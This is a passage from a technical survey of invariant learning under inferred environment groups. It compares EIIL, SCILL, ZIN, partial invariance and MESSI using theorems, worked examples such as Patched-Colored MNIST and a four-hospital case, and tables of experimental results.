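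Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* by comparing training objectives on identical groups. Their method also infers groups from side information, but it gives more weight to difficult examples within each group and uses those weights in both the loss and the penalty. In the hardest setting of a simulation with known environments, worst-group accuracy was 60.5% with the weights in the loss alone and 68.4% with them in both.

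## When do inferred groups leave a spurious feature in place?

An invariance penalty can remove a spurious feature only if the feature's relation to the label differs between groups. If the data contain two spurious features and only one meets this condition, the model can still use the other. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, proposed two tests that apply to any set of groups, however formed. Falsity exposure requires that every spurious feature that helps predict the label vary in its relation to the label across groups. Label balance requires the classes to occur in the same proportions in every group.

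### The two tests

Let $X_{inv}$ and $X_{sp}$ be the invariant and spurious features. The groups may depend on $X_{sp}$ and the label $Y$, but on $X_{inv}$ only through these two. The central assumption is that $X_{inv}$ and $X_{sp}$ are independent given $Y$. For example, among ill patients, the state of the lungs must not help predict the mark that the scanner left on the image.

Two causal graphs satisfy this assumption. In one, the invariant features cause the label and the label causes the spurious features. In the other, the label causes both kinds of feature. The analysis leaves out graphs in which the environment links the two kinds directly, because invariance alone may fail to remove the spurious features in those graphs.

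Falsity exposure holds if, for every function $h$ of the spurious features,

$$P(Y\mid h(X_{sp}),g)=P(Y\mid h(X_{sp}),g')\ \text{ for all } g,g' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(Y\mid h(X_{sp}))=P(Y).$$

In other words, a spurious feature may look invariant across the groups only if it is useless for predicting the label. Label balance holds if, for all groups $g,g'$ and all classes $y,y'$ that occur in both,

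$$\frac{P(Y=y\mid g)}{P(Y=y'\mid g)}=\frac{P(Y=y\mid g')}{P(Y=y'\mid g')}.$$

One formula shows why both matter. Under the independence assumption, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y\mid x_{inv},h,g)\;\propto\;\frac{P(y\mid x_{inv})\,P(y\mid h,g)}{P(y)}.$$

If $P(y\mid h,g)$ is the same in every group, the left-hand side is too. Together, the invariant features and $h$ then satisfy the invariance constraint and predict better than the invariant features alone. Theorem 4.2 of the paper therefore states that when falsity exposure fails, the best invariant predictor is $P(Y\mid X_{inv},h(X_{sp}))$, which makes errors when the spurious relation shifts.

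If $h$ is a constant, the factor $P(y\mid h,g)$ becomes $P(y\mid g)$, the class mix of the group. Unequal class mixes make even the invariant features look unstable, as in the earlier example of a hospital record that depended on the diagnosis. By Theorem 4.4, when label balance fails, the spurious features change the distribution of every function that satisfies the invariance constraint within at least one class. The theorem needs an exception for features that determine the label exactly, because its proof divides by probabilities that are zero in that case.

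Groups inferred from real data can be far from label-balanced. Chen and colleagues applied EIIL's grouping step to the sentence-pair data set MultiNLI (MNLI) and found that the ratio of label 0 to label 1 was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other. Suppose these two labels are equally common overall, and the invariant features leave them equally likely for some sentence pair. By the formula, the probability of label 0 rather than label 1 is then 74% in one group and 15% in the other. A penalty that enforced the full constraint would therefore push the model away from the features it should keep.

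Class proportions matter for real environments too. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* notes that IRM can find invariant relations when the label causes the text, as long as class proportions stay the same across environments. IRM raised accuracy from 14.7% to 72.8% on a task of telling thrillers from romances, in which inserted words misled the model in the test data. These experiments all used balanced classes, so they do not measure how much imbalance would reduce accuracy.

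### Two spurious features of unequal strength

Inferred groups can satisfy label balance but not falsity exposure. In Proposition 4.5, Chen and colleagues consider two binary spurious features that are independent given the label, one a stronger predictor than the other. A reference model given only these features follows the stronger one whenever they disagree, so its predictions always match the stronger feature. Its mistakes therefore depend only on that feature, and splitting the data by those mistakes does not change how the weaker feature relates to the label.

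Patched-Colored MNIST (PC-MNIST), which the team built to test this, adds a small black patch to the coloured digits. The patch's position is a second spurious feature. In training, colour matches the label 90% of the time, the patch 70% and shape 75%. For 10,000 images with equally common classes, the split looks like this:

| Group | Images | Colour matches the label | Patch matches the label | Shape matches the label |
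|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model right | 9,000 | 9,000 (100%) | 6,300 (70%) | 6,750 (75%) |
| Reference model wrong | 1,000 | 0 (0%) | 700 (70%) | 750 (75%) |

Each group is half class 1 and half class 0. In both groups, therefore, 70% of the images whose patch indicates class 1 belong to class 1. The patch satisfies the invariance constraint exactly as well as shape does.

Giving the reference model access to shape would not change the split. The odds in favour of colour are 9 to 1, and patch and shape together reach only 7 to 1 (7/3 × 3), so even the most accurate predictor follows colour on every image.

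A predictor that uses shape alone has a cross-entropy loss of 0.562. Adding the patch lowers the loss to 0.500, and the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties are zero for both predictors. Invariant learning therefore selects the predictor that uses the patch, which agrees with the proposition.

The patch does less harm in this example than the proposition might suggest. Shape predicts the label with odds of 3 to 1 and the patch with odds of 2.33 to 1, so the ideal combined predictor still follows shape when the two disagree. In the test set, where colour and patch are unrelated to the label, its loss rises to 0.63 but its accuracy stays at 75%. The patch would change the predicted class only if it were more reliable than shape.

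The proof's assumption that the classes are equally common also restricts the result, although the proof makes it "without loss of generality". Suppose 66% of examples belong to class 1, the stronger feature indicates class 1 for 70% of examples, and it is right 90% of the time whichever class it indicates. Class 1 then makes up 70% of the correct predictions and 30% of the mistakes, so both tests can be relevant at once. Reweighting the classes would restore the balance, but it would also make the weaker spurious feature look invariant again.

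### SCILL

Chen and colleagues' remedy, SCILL, divides the data by what the reference model predicts instead of whether it is right. Within each stratum, the predictions should be independent of the label. The algorithm, for two classes, works as follows:

1. Put all the training examples in one set.
2. Compare the average log-odds that the reference model gives to the examples of each class in that set, using a two-sample t-test.
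3. If the t-statistic exceeds a threshold, usually 10, split the set at the median prediction and test each half in the same way. Otherwise, keep the set as a group.
4. Give each example of class $y$ in group $g$ the weight $P(y)/P(y\mid g)$, so that every group has the same class mix as the whole data set.

The weighted groups then go to IRM, V-REx or another invariance method. A t-test compares only averages, so it can accept a group in which the predictions still carry some information about the label.

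On PC-MNIST, an ideal reference model that used only colour and patch would make four different predictions, one for each combination. The strata and their weights would be:

| Class indicated by colour, patch | Images in class 1 | Images in class 0 | Weight for class 1 | Weight for class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 3,150 | 150 | 0.52 | 11.0 |
| 1, 0 | 1,350 | 350 | 0.63 | 2.43 |
| 0, 1 | 350 | 1,350 | 2.43 | 0.63 |
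| 0, 0 | 150 | 3,150 | 11.0 | 0.52 |

After weighting, each stratum is half class 1 and half class 0, so neither colour nor patch helps to predict the label. Shape still matches the label 75% of the time. The drawback is that the 300 images with a weight of 11 account for a quarter of the total loss, because the objective counts every stratum equally.

The class weights are essential because shape looks very unstable without them. In the unweighted top stratum, 98% of images whose shape indicates class 1 belong to class 1, compared with 12.5% in the bottom stratum. Colour and patch together look stable because each combination occurs in only one stratum. The earlier split of Colored MNIST into red and green images has the same fault, and class weights would repair it too.

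Theorem 5.1 guarantees a predictor free of the spurious features if the strata are exact and the reference model uses only the spurious features and uses them optimally. The condition on the reference model is demanding. If the model also used shape, and used all the features optimally, its prediction would contain all the available information about the label. With exact strata and weights, no feature would then have any predictive value.

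The calculation also raises doubt about whether the penalty is needed. With ideal strata, colour and patch are unrelated to the label in the weighted data as a whole, so a model trained on those data in the ordinary way would not rely on them. The penalty would help only if the strata were imperfect. The reported ablations remove the weights or change the groups, but none keeps the weights and drops the penalty.

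### SCILL against EIIL

Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on PC-MNIST and on HANS, a test set of sentence pairs designed so that word overlap does not predict the answer. They trained the language models on MNLI. Both methods used the same reference model. For language, this was a classifier built on hand-chosen features, such as the share of words the two sentences have in common, so the gains on language depend on people having already identified the spurious features.

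The table gives test accuracy with IRMv1 as the penalty. The columns differ in which data the team used to choose the settings: data like the training data, validation data sorted into the inferred groups and reweighted, or data like the test data. "True" groups are defined by the known colour and patch.

| | PC-MNIST, training-like | PC-MNIST, inferred groups | PC-MNIST, test-like | HANS, training-like | HANS, inferred groups |
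|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.6% | – | 54.5% | 64.9% | – |
| EIIL | 50.6% | 51.0% | 63.6% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| EIIL with class weights | – | – | – | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| SCILL | 62.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 69.8% |
| SCILL without class weights | 51.0% | 50.9% | 53.5% | 64.3% | 65.6% |
| True right/wrong groups | 50.7% | 50.7% | 63.9% | – | – |
| True strata with class weights | 61.1% | 70.9% | 70.2% | – | – |
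| True strata with wrong weights | 58.8% | 56.2% | 59.4% | – | – |

SCILL beat EIIL under every selection rule, and also with V-REx and two other penalties. The gap on PC-MNIST is largest when the settings are chosen using the inferred groups, and accuracy on training-like data helps explain it. EIIL scored 69.8% on that data and 51.0% on the test set, while a model that followed only the patch would score 70% and 50%. EIIL had apparently stopped using colour and switched to the patch, the weaker spurious feature, as the proposition predicts. It had apparently also neglected shape, which it does not predict. The patch is probably easier for a network to learn than the shapes of ten digits.

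When settings were chosen on test-like data, EIIL's shortfall had a different explanation, which is that the model still used colour. Its accuracy on training-like data was 78.0%, and a model using only shape and patch cannot exceed 75%. The shortfall is therefore not a clean test of the proposition.

Removing the class weights from SCILL eliminated its gain on PC-MNIST with IRMv1 and nearly all of its gain on HANS. V-REx kept more of the gain, scoring 61.6% on PC-MNIST with test-like selection. This fits the calculation above. A well-calibrated predictor based on colour and patch has no IRMv1 penalty in the unweighted strata, but its risk is 0.18 in two of them and 0.51 in the other two, a difference that V-REx penalises. The weights also have to be accurate. With the true strata, dividing the estimated share of one class by 1.2 lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 65.4%.

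SCILL's results depended on the threshold too. Thresholds from 10 to 20 gave 67.5% to 68.2% with test-like selection, while a threshold of 5, which made 15 groups, gave 58.8%. A rule based on p-values made 23 groups and still reached 66.8%, so over-splitting does not fully explain the drop.

SCILL gained four points on HANS but lost about 1.4 points on MNLI. Two earlier methods that adjust the training loss using the same kind of reference model, without groups or an invariance penalty, scored 69.2% and 69.1% on HANS, and one of them lost nothing on MNLI. This strengthens the suspicion that most of SCILL's gain comes from the weights.

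### What class weights can repair

Whether reweighting helps depends on which test the groups fail.

| Groups | Falsity exposure | Label balance | Do class weights repair them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random halves of the data | Fail | Pass | No |
| EIIL on Colored MNIST | Pass | Pass | Not needed |
| EIIL on PC-MNIST | Fail | Pass | No |
| EIIL on MNLI | Not measured | Fail | No gain on HANS |
| Red and green images, Colored MNIST | Pass | Fail | Yes |
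| SCILL's strata, ideal reference model | Pass | Fail | Yes |

EIIL's groups on PC-MNIST already had class ratios of 1 to 1.03 and 1 to 1.04, so reweighting could correct almost nothing. Chen and colleagues take the lack of improvement on HANS as evidence that EIIL's groups on MNLI also fail falsity exposure. That inference is indirect, since a noisy reference model could also prevent improvement.

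They also judge that HRM's clusters fail label balance, but on Colored MNIST, HRM's clustering objective favours the same balanced groups that EIIL finds. Clusters based on arbitrary spurious features guarantee neither property.

If groups are compared class by class, as in PGI, they no longer need label balance, but they still need falsity exposure. When settings were chosen on the inferred groups, EIIL with PGI scored 50.6% on PC-MNIST, no better than EIIL with IRMv1. EDNIL's label independence loss has the same limitation, whereas ZIN's second condition covers every spurious feature.

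### Removing one feature can increase reliance on another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that reducing a model's reliance on one spurious feature often increased its reliance on others. They showed this on ImageNet and on UrbanCars, where a car's body type is the label and both the background and a nearby object are spurious. They criticised earlier work for assuming that training data contain only one spurious feature. The UrbanCars training set has 4,000 images of each class, so overall class imbalance cannot explain the effect there.

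Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, worked out when this happens in a linear model whose features are independent given the label. A feature that matches the label with probability $\rho$ has strength $s=\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$. The analysis concerns edits that randomise a feature, such as replacing an image's background, but the same sum applies to an ideal predictor after a penalty has removed a feature. If the invariant feature indicates the correct class, the prediction is right exactly when

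$$s_{inv}+\sum_{\text{helpful}} s_j-\sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j>0,$$

where the sums cover the spurious features still in use. Removing a helpful spurious feature therefore harms the images on which it was outvoting a misleading one. Accuracy on the worst combination never falls, because in that combination every remaining spurious feature misleads.

Suppose the patch in PC-MNIST matched the label 80% of the time instead of 70%. The strengths of colour, patch and shape would be 2.20, 1.39 and 1.10. When only the patch doesn't match the label, the sum is 1.91 with colour and −0.29 without it, so removing colour turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. When neither colour nor patch matches, the prediction is wrong either way. At the original 70%, the patch's strength is 0.85, less than shape's, so removing colour alone makes every combination correct.

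Alavi tested the rule on images of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with a watermark as a second spurious feature. Randomising the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. In another experiment, randomising four of eight spurious features lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading. Alavi discloses that generative AI helped draft the proofs and design the experiments, so the results are worth checking independently, although the simulations agree closely with the theory.

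These results suggest looking for spurious features in rounds, since a model's mistakes reveal the strongest one first. In one of Alavi's runs, the watermark appeared among the suspected causes only after the background was addressed. But repeating EIIL would be risky because, after the first round on PC-MNIST, the ideal predictor follows shape. Its mistakes would then make shape look unstable and leave the patch in place. Alavi's procedure avoids this by checking whether each edit preserves the label, which requires outside knowledge of what the label means.

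That knowledge is hard to automate. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy was 20.0% for ERM, 80.5% for group DRO with human groups, and 94.1% for Alavi's method when it could choose from exact edits prepared for the data set. When an image generator made the edits, the method's accuracy fell to 72.0%. JTT, which gives more weight to examples a first model gets wrong, closed the background gap but widened the gap for the nearby object. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) searches a trained model's internal representation for features that act as spurious predictors, then retrains the last layer without group labels. In Alavi's comparison, it reached 88.5% on UrbanCars but did not improve on ERM on Spawrious, a set of synthetic images with misleading backgrounds.

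## When is it better to require invariance across only some environments?

Each added environment can shrink the set of features that count as invariant, so one unusual environment can lead an invariance penalty to remove a feature that is reliable everywhere else, including where people will use the model. Partial invariance applies the penalty only within a set of related environments. This keeps more predictive information but gives less protection in an environment unlike those in the set.

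### One flag with two meanings

Suppose four hospitals have equal numbers of patients, half of whom are ill. A shadow on the lung scan matches the diagnosis for 75% of patients in every hospital. In hospitals A, B and C, staff flag the records of suspected cases, and the flag matches the diagnosis for 90% of patients. In hospital D, staff flag the records of patients whom a doctor has cleared, so the flag matches for only 10%. Given the diagnosis, the shadow and the flag are independent.

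With a strong penalty across all four hospitals, the model uses only the shadow and ignores the flag. A model trained only on A, B and C, with a penalty across those three, uses both features and follows the flag when they disagree. Merging all four hospitals into one group removes the penalty. The flag matches the diagnosis 70% of the time on average across the four, so the model uses both features but follows the shadow when they disagree. The table gives each model's accuracy and cross-entropy loss.

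| Training | Accuracy, hospital like A–C | Accuracy, hospital like D | Loss, like A–C | Loss, like D | Loss, training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty across all four | 75% | 75% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Penalty across A, B and C | 90% | 10% | 0.28 | 1.70 | 0.63 |
| All four merged | 75% | 75% | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

The penalty across hospitals A, B and C is right for a new hospital that uses the flag as they do. If the flag could mean anything at the new hospital, the penalty across all four is right, because it produces a model that ignores the flag. Merging is right when the test patients come from the same mix of hospitals as the training patients. For a hospital known to resemble D, the penalty across all four is the best of these choices, but a model trained on D alone would reach 90% by using the flag in reverse.

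If the new hospital resembles A–C with probability $p$ and D otherwise, the penalty across all four hospitals has the lowest expected loss when $p$ is below about 63%. Merging is best between 63% and 90%. The penalty across only A–C is best above 90%, so a user needs strong evidence before leaving D out. Unlabelled records from the new hospital could provide that evidence, because the shadow and the flag agree for 70% of patients in hospitals like A–C and for 30% in hospitals like D.

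The penalty across A, B and C has no effect in this example, since neither feature varies among them. It would have an effect if the scans also carried a scanner mark that predicted illness better in A than in C. The penalty would then remove the mark, while ordinary training on the three hospitals would keep it. But if all three used the same scanner, the mark would look as stable as the flag, and the model would keep both. A good set of environments therefore varies in the features to remove but not in those worth keeping.

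### What each added environment costs

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, proved a general version of this cost. They choose a representation $Z$ that maximises

$$I(Z;Y)-\lambda\sum_{i<j} I\big(Z;D \mid Y,\, D\in\{i,j\}\big),$$

where $Y$ is the label, $D$ is the environment and the sum covers every pair of environments under the penalty. Each term in the sum measures how much the representation reveals about which of two environments an example came from, once the label is known. These terms cannot be negative, so adding an environment can only lower the objective. If the best representation makes every term zero, the objective equals $I(Z;Y)$, and the information kept about the label cannot rise as the set grows. For patients in hospitals A–C, the shadow and flag together carry 0.42 nats of information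 about the diagnosis, and the shadow alone carries 0.13.

The proof computes $I(Z;Y)$ on the same population before and after an environment is added, but a new environment normally brings new examples. The theorem also does not cover accuracy in an unseen environment, where the lost information might have been misleading.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect on rotated, coloured digits, keeping the total number of training images fixed. They used CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across all environments. Its accuracy rose from 51% with three environments to 72% with nine, then fell to 69% with 17. With a penalty 500 times as heavy, accuracy peaked at 68% and fell to 60%. This is weak evidence for the theorem, because each environment had less than a fifth as many images when there were 17 as when there were three, and having too few images per environment could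 also explain the fall. The digit's shape also stays informative in every environment, so the theorem gives no particular reason to expect a loss.

### Is such a feature spurious by definition?

A feature is invariant or spurious only relative to the environments considered. The flag is spurious across all the hospitals because its relation to the diagnosis changes between them, but it is invariant across A, B and C, so keeping it need not defeat the purpose of invariant learning. Even the shadow might fail in a fifth hospital with a different kind of scanner, and requiring stability in every conceivable environment could leave no useful features.

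A feature can also change its effect while remaining a genuine cause. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, give the example

$$y = x_1 + c\,x_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad x_3 = y + \text{other noise},$$

where $c$ is 1 in some environments and −1 in others. Here $x_2$ always influences $y$, while $x_3$ is only an effect of $y$. IRM across all the environments keeps $x_1$ alone. If the user first sorts the environments by the sign of $c$, IRM can keep $x_2$ within each set and still discard $x_3$, provided that the noise in $y$ varies within the set.

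If $x_1$, $x_2$ and the noise in $y$ all have variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is $2\sigma^2$ with $x_1$ alone and $\sigma^2$ with both causes. Choosing the model with the wrong sign raises the error to $5\sigma^2$. Sorting the environments therefore lowers the expected error only if the user picks the right model more than three quarters of the time. The critic is right about cases where nobody can tell which set the test environment belongs to, because a user who has seen one reversal has good reason to expect another.

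### Sorting the environments

Choraria and colleagues assume that the user has a reference environment that resembles the test environment, and an oracle that determines whether any other environment is close to it. Without these, the user would have to try different subsets of environments, and ten environments have 1,013 subsets of two or more.

In their model, the outcome is a weighted sum of $c$ independent causes plus noise. One cause has the same weight everywhere. Each environment draws its other weights at random from a list of possible values for each cause. The oracle accepts an environment if at most $\delta$ of its weights differ from those of the reference. Suppose the user wants to keep a second cause with $k$ possible weights, and every remaining cause has more than $\alpha k$. Theorem 1 states that IRM on $m$ accepted environments then recovers the second cause with probability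 at least

$$\left(\frac{p}{p+1}\right)^m, \qquad p=\frac{(c-1-\delta)\,\alpha}{\delta}.$$

With 20 causes, $\delta=2$ and $\alpha=3$, this is 82% for five environments and 68% for ten. Each accepted environment adds data but also raises the chance that the oracle has accepted one where the useful cause has a different weight.

The theorem also requires a training environment in which only the two causes to be kept affect the outcome. This requirement is much stronger than it first appears, because the proof includes this environment in the accepted set, which limits the reference environment to at most $\delta$ other active causes.

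Close environments are also rare in this model. If 18 causes have seven possible weights each, a random environment matches the reference on at least 16 of them about three times in a trillion. A second theorem implies that far fewer environments are enough, but its formula uses the probability that a weight stays the same where it should use the probability that the weight changes. Choraria and colleagues consider the worst-case number infeasible. Sorting can work in practice only if real environments come in families, such as neighbouring years. Choraria and colleagues add that ERM would probably beat both forms of IRM in this simplified model, which contains no spurious features.

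Zheng argues that more training environments generally improve ordinary training. But the paper's bound on error in new environments includes the average distance between the training and test distributions, so adding an environment far from the test distribution can loosen the bound even though it supplies more examples. This is another reason to prefer related environments.

### Experiments with related years

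Choraria and colleagues tested two versions of their method. Partitioning trains only on the chosen environments. Conditioning minimises the ordinary loss on all environments but applies the penalty only to the chosen ones, so it wastes less data. In the hospital example, conditioning would keep D in the ordinary loss, so D's reversed flags would still influence the model.

Three of the tasks sorted the environments by time, on the assumption that recent years resemble future ones. The models predicted house prices, labelled terms in scientific papers, and distinguished papers at one conference from those at another. The table gives squared errors for house prices and accuracy for the other tasks, all measured on years later than those in training.

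| Training | House prices, mean error | House prices, worst decade | Scientific terms | Conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, all years | 0.475 | 1.037 | 80.0% | 86.2% |
| ERM, recent years | 0.431 | 0.963 | 80.4% | 87.5% |
| IRM, all years | 0.522 | 1.129 | 79.5% | 84.6% |
| Partial invariance, partitioning | 0.427 | 0.873 | 80.7% | 88.2% |
| Partial invariance, conditioning | 0.490 | 1.035 | 80.7% | 85.3% |

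Partitioning beat IRM on every task, but most of its advantage over ERM came from dropping the older years, which helped ERM nearly as much. The remaining gaps on the two text tasks were smaller than the variation between runs. The penalty itself helped most clearly on the worst decade of house prices, where the error fell from 0.963 to 0.873.

Another experiment trained a model to tell cats from dogs and tested it on dogs photographed on shelves. The team measured how closely each training context was related to the test context, then trained on the nearer ones. Partial invariance averaged 72.9% over four levels of distance, compared with 62.4% for ERM and 66.6% for ERM on the nearer photographs. But at one distance, partial invariance scored 48.7% and ordinary IRM 75.7%. Adding a tenth of the discarded photographs raised the partial invariance score to 72.7%, which suggests that it had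 too little data. The ranking at any one distance is unreliable because each score averages three runs, with standard deviations of up to 19 points.

Partial invariance did not help when the test data contained the same contexts as the training data in different proportions. When the rare combinations of animal and setting made up 12% of the training data, worst-group accuracy was 72.2% for ERM, 33.6% for IRM, and between 51.8% and 60.4% for the versions of partial invariance. The test set gave every combination equal weight, so no subset of the training data was more relevant than the rest.

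### Letting a network choose the subsets

Nguyen and colleagues' method, MESSI, avoids sorting by hand. It is a mixture of experts, in which six small networks (the experts) process the output of a shared image network. For each image, a router assigns a weight to each expert. Each expert is meant to learn features that are stable across the environments it serves.

For expert $m$, let $\rho^{(m)}_{i,c}$ be the average weight that the router gives it on images of class $c$ from environment $i$. MESSI aligns that class between environments $i$ and $j$ with strength

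$$a^{(m)}_{ijc}=\sigma\big(\alpha\rho^{(m)}_{i,c}\big)\,\sigma\big(\alpha\rho^{(m)}_{j,c}\big).$$

It multiplies this strength by the optimal transport distance between the two sets of features, which measures how far one set must be moved to match the other. Other terms push the router to use few experts for each image but all of them overall, and push the experts to differ from one another. The method needs environment labels only during training.

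The selection is softer than the idea suggests. If $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as the notation implies, then at the published setting $\alpha=4$ the strength is 0.96 for a pair that an expert fully serves and still 0.25 for a pair that it never serves.

The router must also be able to identify the right subset from the image. Nguyen and colleagues use a four-environment example to show that separate representations can preserve information that a globally invariant one loses. One feature equals the label in two environments and a second feature equals it in the other two, while the other feature is noise in each case. But if the noise is a fair coin flip, the inputs look the same in all four environments, so no router could identify which feature equals the label. When the two features disagree, a router can do no better than chance, which limits overall accuracy to 75%. A globally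 invariant model that uses the sum of the two features reaches the same accuracy.

The main tests used four image datasets from DomainBed, with models trained on all but one environment and tested on the one left out. GMoE is an earlier mixture-of-experts model that lacks MESSI's alignment loss. ResNet-50 and DeiT-S are pretrained image networks.

| Method | Image network | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
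|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | ResNet-50 | 81.1% | 58.2% | 38.7% | 30.6% | 52.2% |
| ERM | ResNet-50 | 83.8% | 66.6% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 59.8% |
| ERM | DeiT-S | 86.2% | 72.2% | 42.0% | 47.3% | 61.9% |
| GMoE | DeiT-S | 87.3% | 73.5% | 48.2% | 47.8% | 64.2% |
| MESSI | DeiT-S | 90.9% | 76.1% | 49.3% | 48.6% | 66.2% |

Among the DeiT-S models, which are the fair comparison, MESSI leads ERM by 4.3 points and GMoE by 2.0. Replacing optimal transport with a distance measure that takes less compute lowered MESSI's average to 64.3%, about the same as GMoE's. The optimal transport version took about 12 times as long to train as ERM on ResNet-50.

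On PACS, more than half of MESSI's gain over ERM came from its mixture-of-experts architecture. The same mixture reached 89.1% without alignment and 87.1% when it aligned all the environments equally. Aligning randomly chosen subsets gave 87.0%, so using fewer pairs was not enough. MESSI beat the plain mixture by 1.8 points, but only when it combined its alignment with the terms for confident and balanced routing. Its alignment alone gave 89.0%, and the routing terms alone gave 86.9%.

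MESSI also did well on wildlife photographs from 243 camera locations. Its F1 score, averaged over species, was 33.2 on unseen cameras, compared with 26.7 for GMoE. It also led by about four points on cameras seen in training, so some of the improvement may not come from handling shifts between environments better.

### Re-estimating the part that changes

Unlabelled test data can do more than identify the right subset. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, split the label's distribution into a part that all environments share and a part that each environment can change:

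$$P(Y^e=y\mid X_S^e=x)=\rho_y\big(x,\psi^e(x)\big).$$

Here $X_S$ is a chosen subset of the features. The function $\rho_y$ comes from the labelled training data, and $\psi^e$ comes from the test features alone.

For example, suppose that among patients of a certain age, the ill have an average temperature of 38.5 °C and the healthy 37.0 °C in every hospital. The share who are ill may differ between hospitals, so the relation between age and illness is not invariant. If patients of that age in a new hospital average 37.6 °C, we can calculate, without any diagnoses from that hospital, that the share who are ill is $(37.6-37.0)/(38.5-37.0)$, or 40%.

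The method therefore allows the influence of the label's causes to change between environments, which ordinary invariance forbids. But it needs effects of the label that arise in the same way in every environment, and it needs one fewer of them than there are classes. The features in $X_S$ must include the other direct causes of those effects and must not include any effects of the label. The classes must also differ enough in their average effects for the equations to be solvable. One such effect is enough for two classes, but ten classes require nine unless the user assumes a particular form for the probabilities.

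The algorithm searches for effects and features by minimising an estimate of the test error plus a penalty that grows when an effect's average prediction error differs between training environments. The estimated test error is the model's own uncertainty, so a choice that gives confident but wrong predictions can score well if its penalty is small. Goddard and Xiang report better results than the baselines they tried, in simulations and on data from an optical device whose conditions experimenters can change. Their error bound includes how much the effects' behaviour changes between training and test, which a user can't measure without test labels.

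## When has grouping raised accuracy on shifted data, and when has it lowered it?

Grouping has raised accuracy on shifted data when the spurious feature's relationship to the label differed between groups, and lowered it when the invariant feature's relationship did. Lin and colleagues produced both outcomes with EIIL in the two-period simulation mentioned earlier by changing only how reliable the two features were.

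### A shift over time

Each example in the simulation has a time between 0 and 1. The sign of the invariant feature matches the label with the same probability, 80% or 90%, at all times. The spurious feature is a noisy number that points to the correct label with probability 99.9% in the first half of the period and 70%, 80% or 90% in the second half. In the four test environments, this probability is 99.9%, 80%, 20% and 10%. ZIN forms its groups from the time and IRM receives the two true halves, while ERM and EIIL receive neither the time nor the halves.

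The table gives accuracy in the worst test environment. The rows are ordered by how well the spurious feature predicts the label compared with the invariant feature, starting with the setting where the spurious feature is the weaker predictor.

| Invariant feature right | Spurious feature right, on average | ERM | EIIL | ZIN | IRM, true halves | EIIL minus ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% | −40.5 |
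| 90% | 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 82.9% | 83.3% | +4.7 |
| 80% | 85% | 25.8% | 49.2% | 75.4% | 75.7% | +23.3 |
| 90% | 95% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 75.9% | 76.5% | +30.4 |
| 80% | 90% | 15.1% | 56.4% | 72.8% | 73.4% | +41.3 |
| 80% | 95% | 7.6% | 59.4% | 64.7% | 65.3% | +51.8 |

In the top row, the invariant feature is the better predictor, so the ERM reference model mostly relies on it and the penalty removes that feature instead of the spurious one, as it did on MCOLOR. EIIL averaged 38.4% accuracy over the four test environments, well below the roughly 52% that the spurious feature alone would give, so the model must also have learned to use the invariant feature partly in reverse.

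In the bottom row, ERM relies on the spurious feature, so EIIL's groups expose that feature, as intended. Between these two settings, EIIL's advantage grows steadily as the spurious feature becomes more predictive relative to the invariant one. Lin and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the failures. There is no guarantee of which features the reference model learns, and it may learn both spurious and invariant ones.

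Part of this trend comes from ERM getting worse. EIIL's worst accuracy stayed between 46.7% and 59.4% in the last five rows, and in two of them it was below the 50% expected from guessing. HRM scored 50% in all six settings and apparently learned nothing useful, but it still beat ERM in five of them. When ERM has learned a feature whose relationship to the label reverses, a method can beat it in the worst environment by doing no better than guessing.

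ZIN came within 0.7 points of IRM in every setting. The theory predicts this, because time separates the two halves exactly and has no other connection with the label. EIIL also failed in a version of the simulation that used places instead of times. In that version, the invariant feature was right 90% of the time and the spurious one was right 85% of the time on average across four areas. EIIL scored 14.0% and ERM scored 59.4%.

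### House prices and hand-cut decades

Lin and colleagues also predicted house prices from 17 variables, such as the number of bedrooms. They trained on houses built between 1900 and 1950, tested on houses built in the following 50 years, and normalised prices within each building year. ZIN used the building year to form groups. The true environments were unknown, so the team split the training period into five decades and used these as the environments for IRM and group DRO.

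| Squared error | Training | Test, mean | Test, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.114 | 0.476 | 0.670 |
| EIIL | 0.684 | 0.963 | 1.391 |
| HRM | 0.347 | 0.462 | 0.572 |
| ZIN | 0.228 | 0.334 | 0.482 |
| IRM, decades | 0.133 | 0.446 | 0.682 |
| Group DRO, decades | 0.121 | 0.689 | 1.005 |

EIIL's errors are high even in training. If prices were normalised to a variance of 1, as is usual, always predicting the average price would give an error of about 1, so EIIL's model was hardly better than that on the test houses. This may be because ERM had relied largely on features that remain useful, which EIIL then penalised. Giving EIIL the building year as an extra input did not help (its worst error was 1.420). The same addition lowered HRM's mean error to 0.422 but raised its worst error slightly, to 0.587.

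When houses were grouped by the decade they were built, IRM did no better than ERM in the worst case, and group DRO did much worse. But ZIN, which learns where to divide the building years, cut the worst error by more than a quarter. The building year therefore contained useful information that grouping by decade missed. Equal ten-year periods can separate similar years and combine dissimilar ones. IRM with hand-chosen periods also failed to beat ERM on two other versions of the house-price task, in the experiments on continuous time and on partial invariance.

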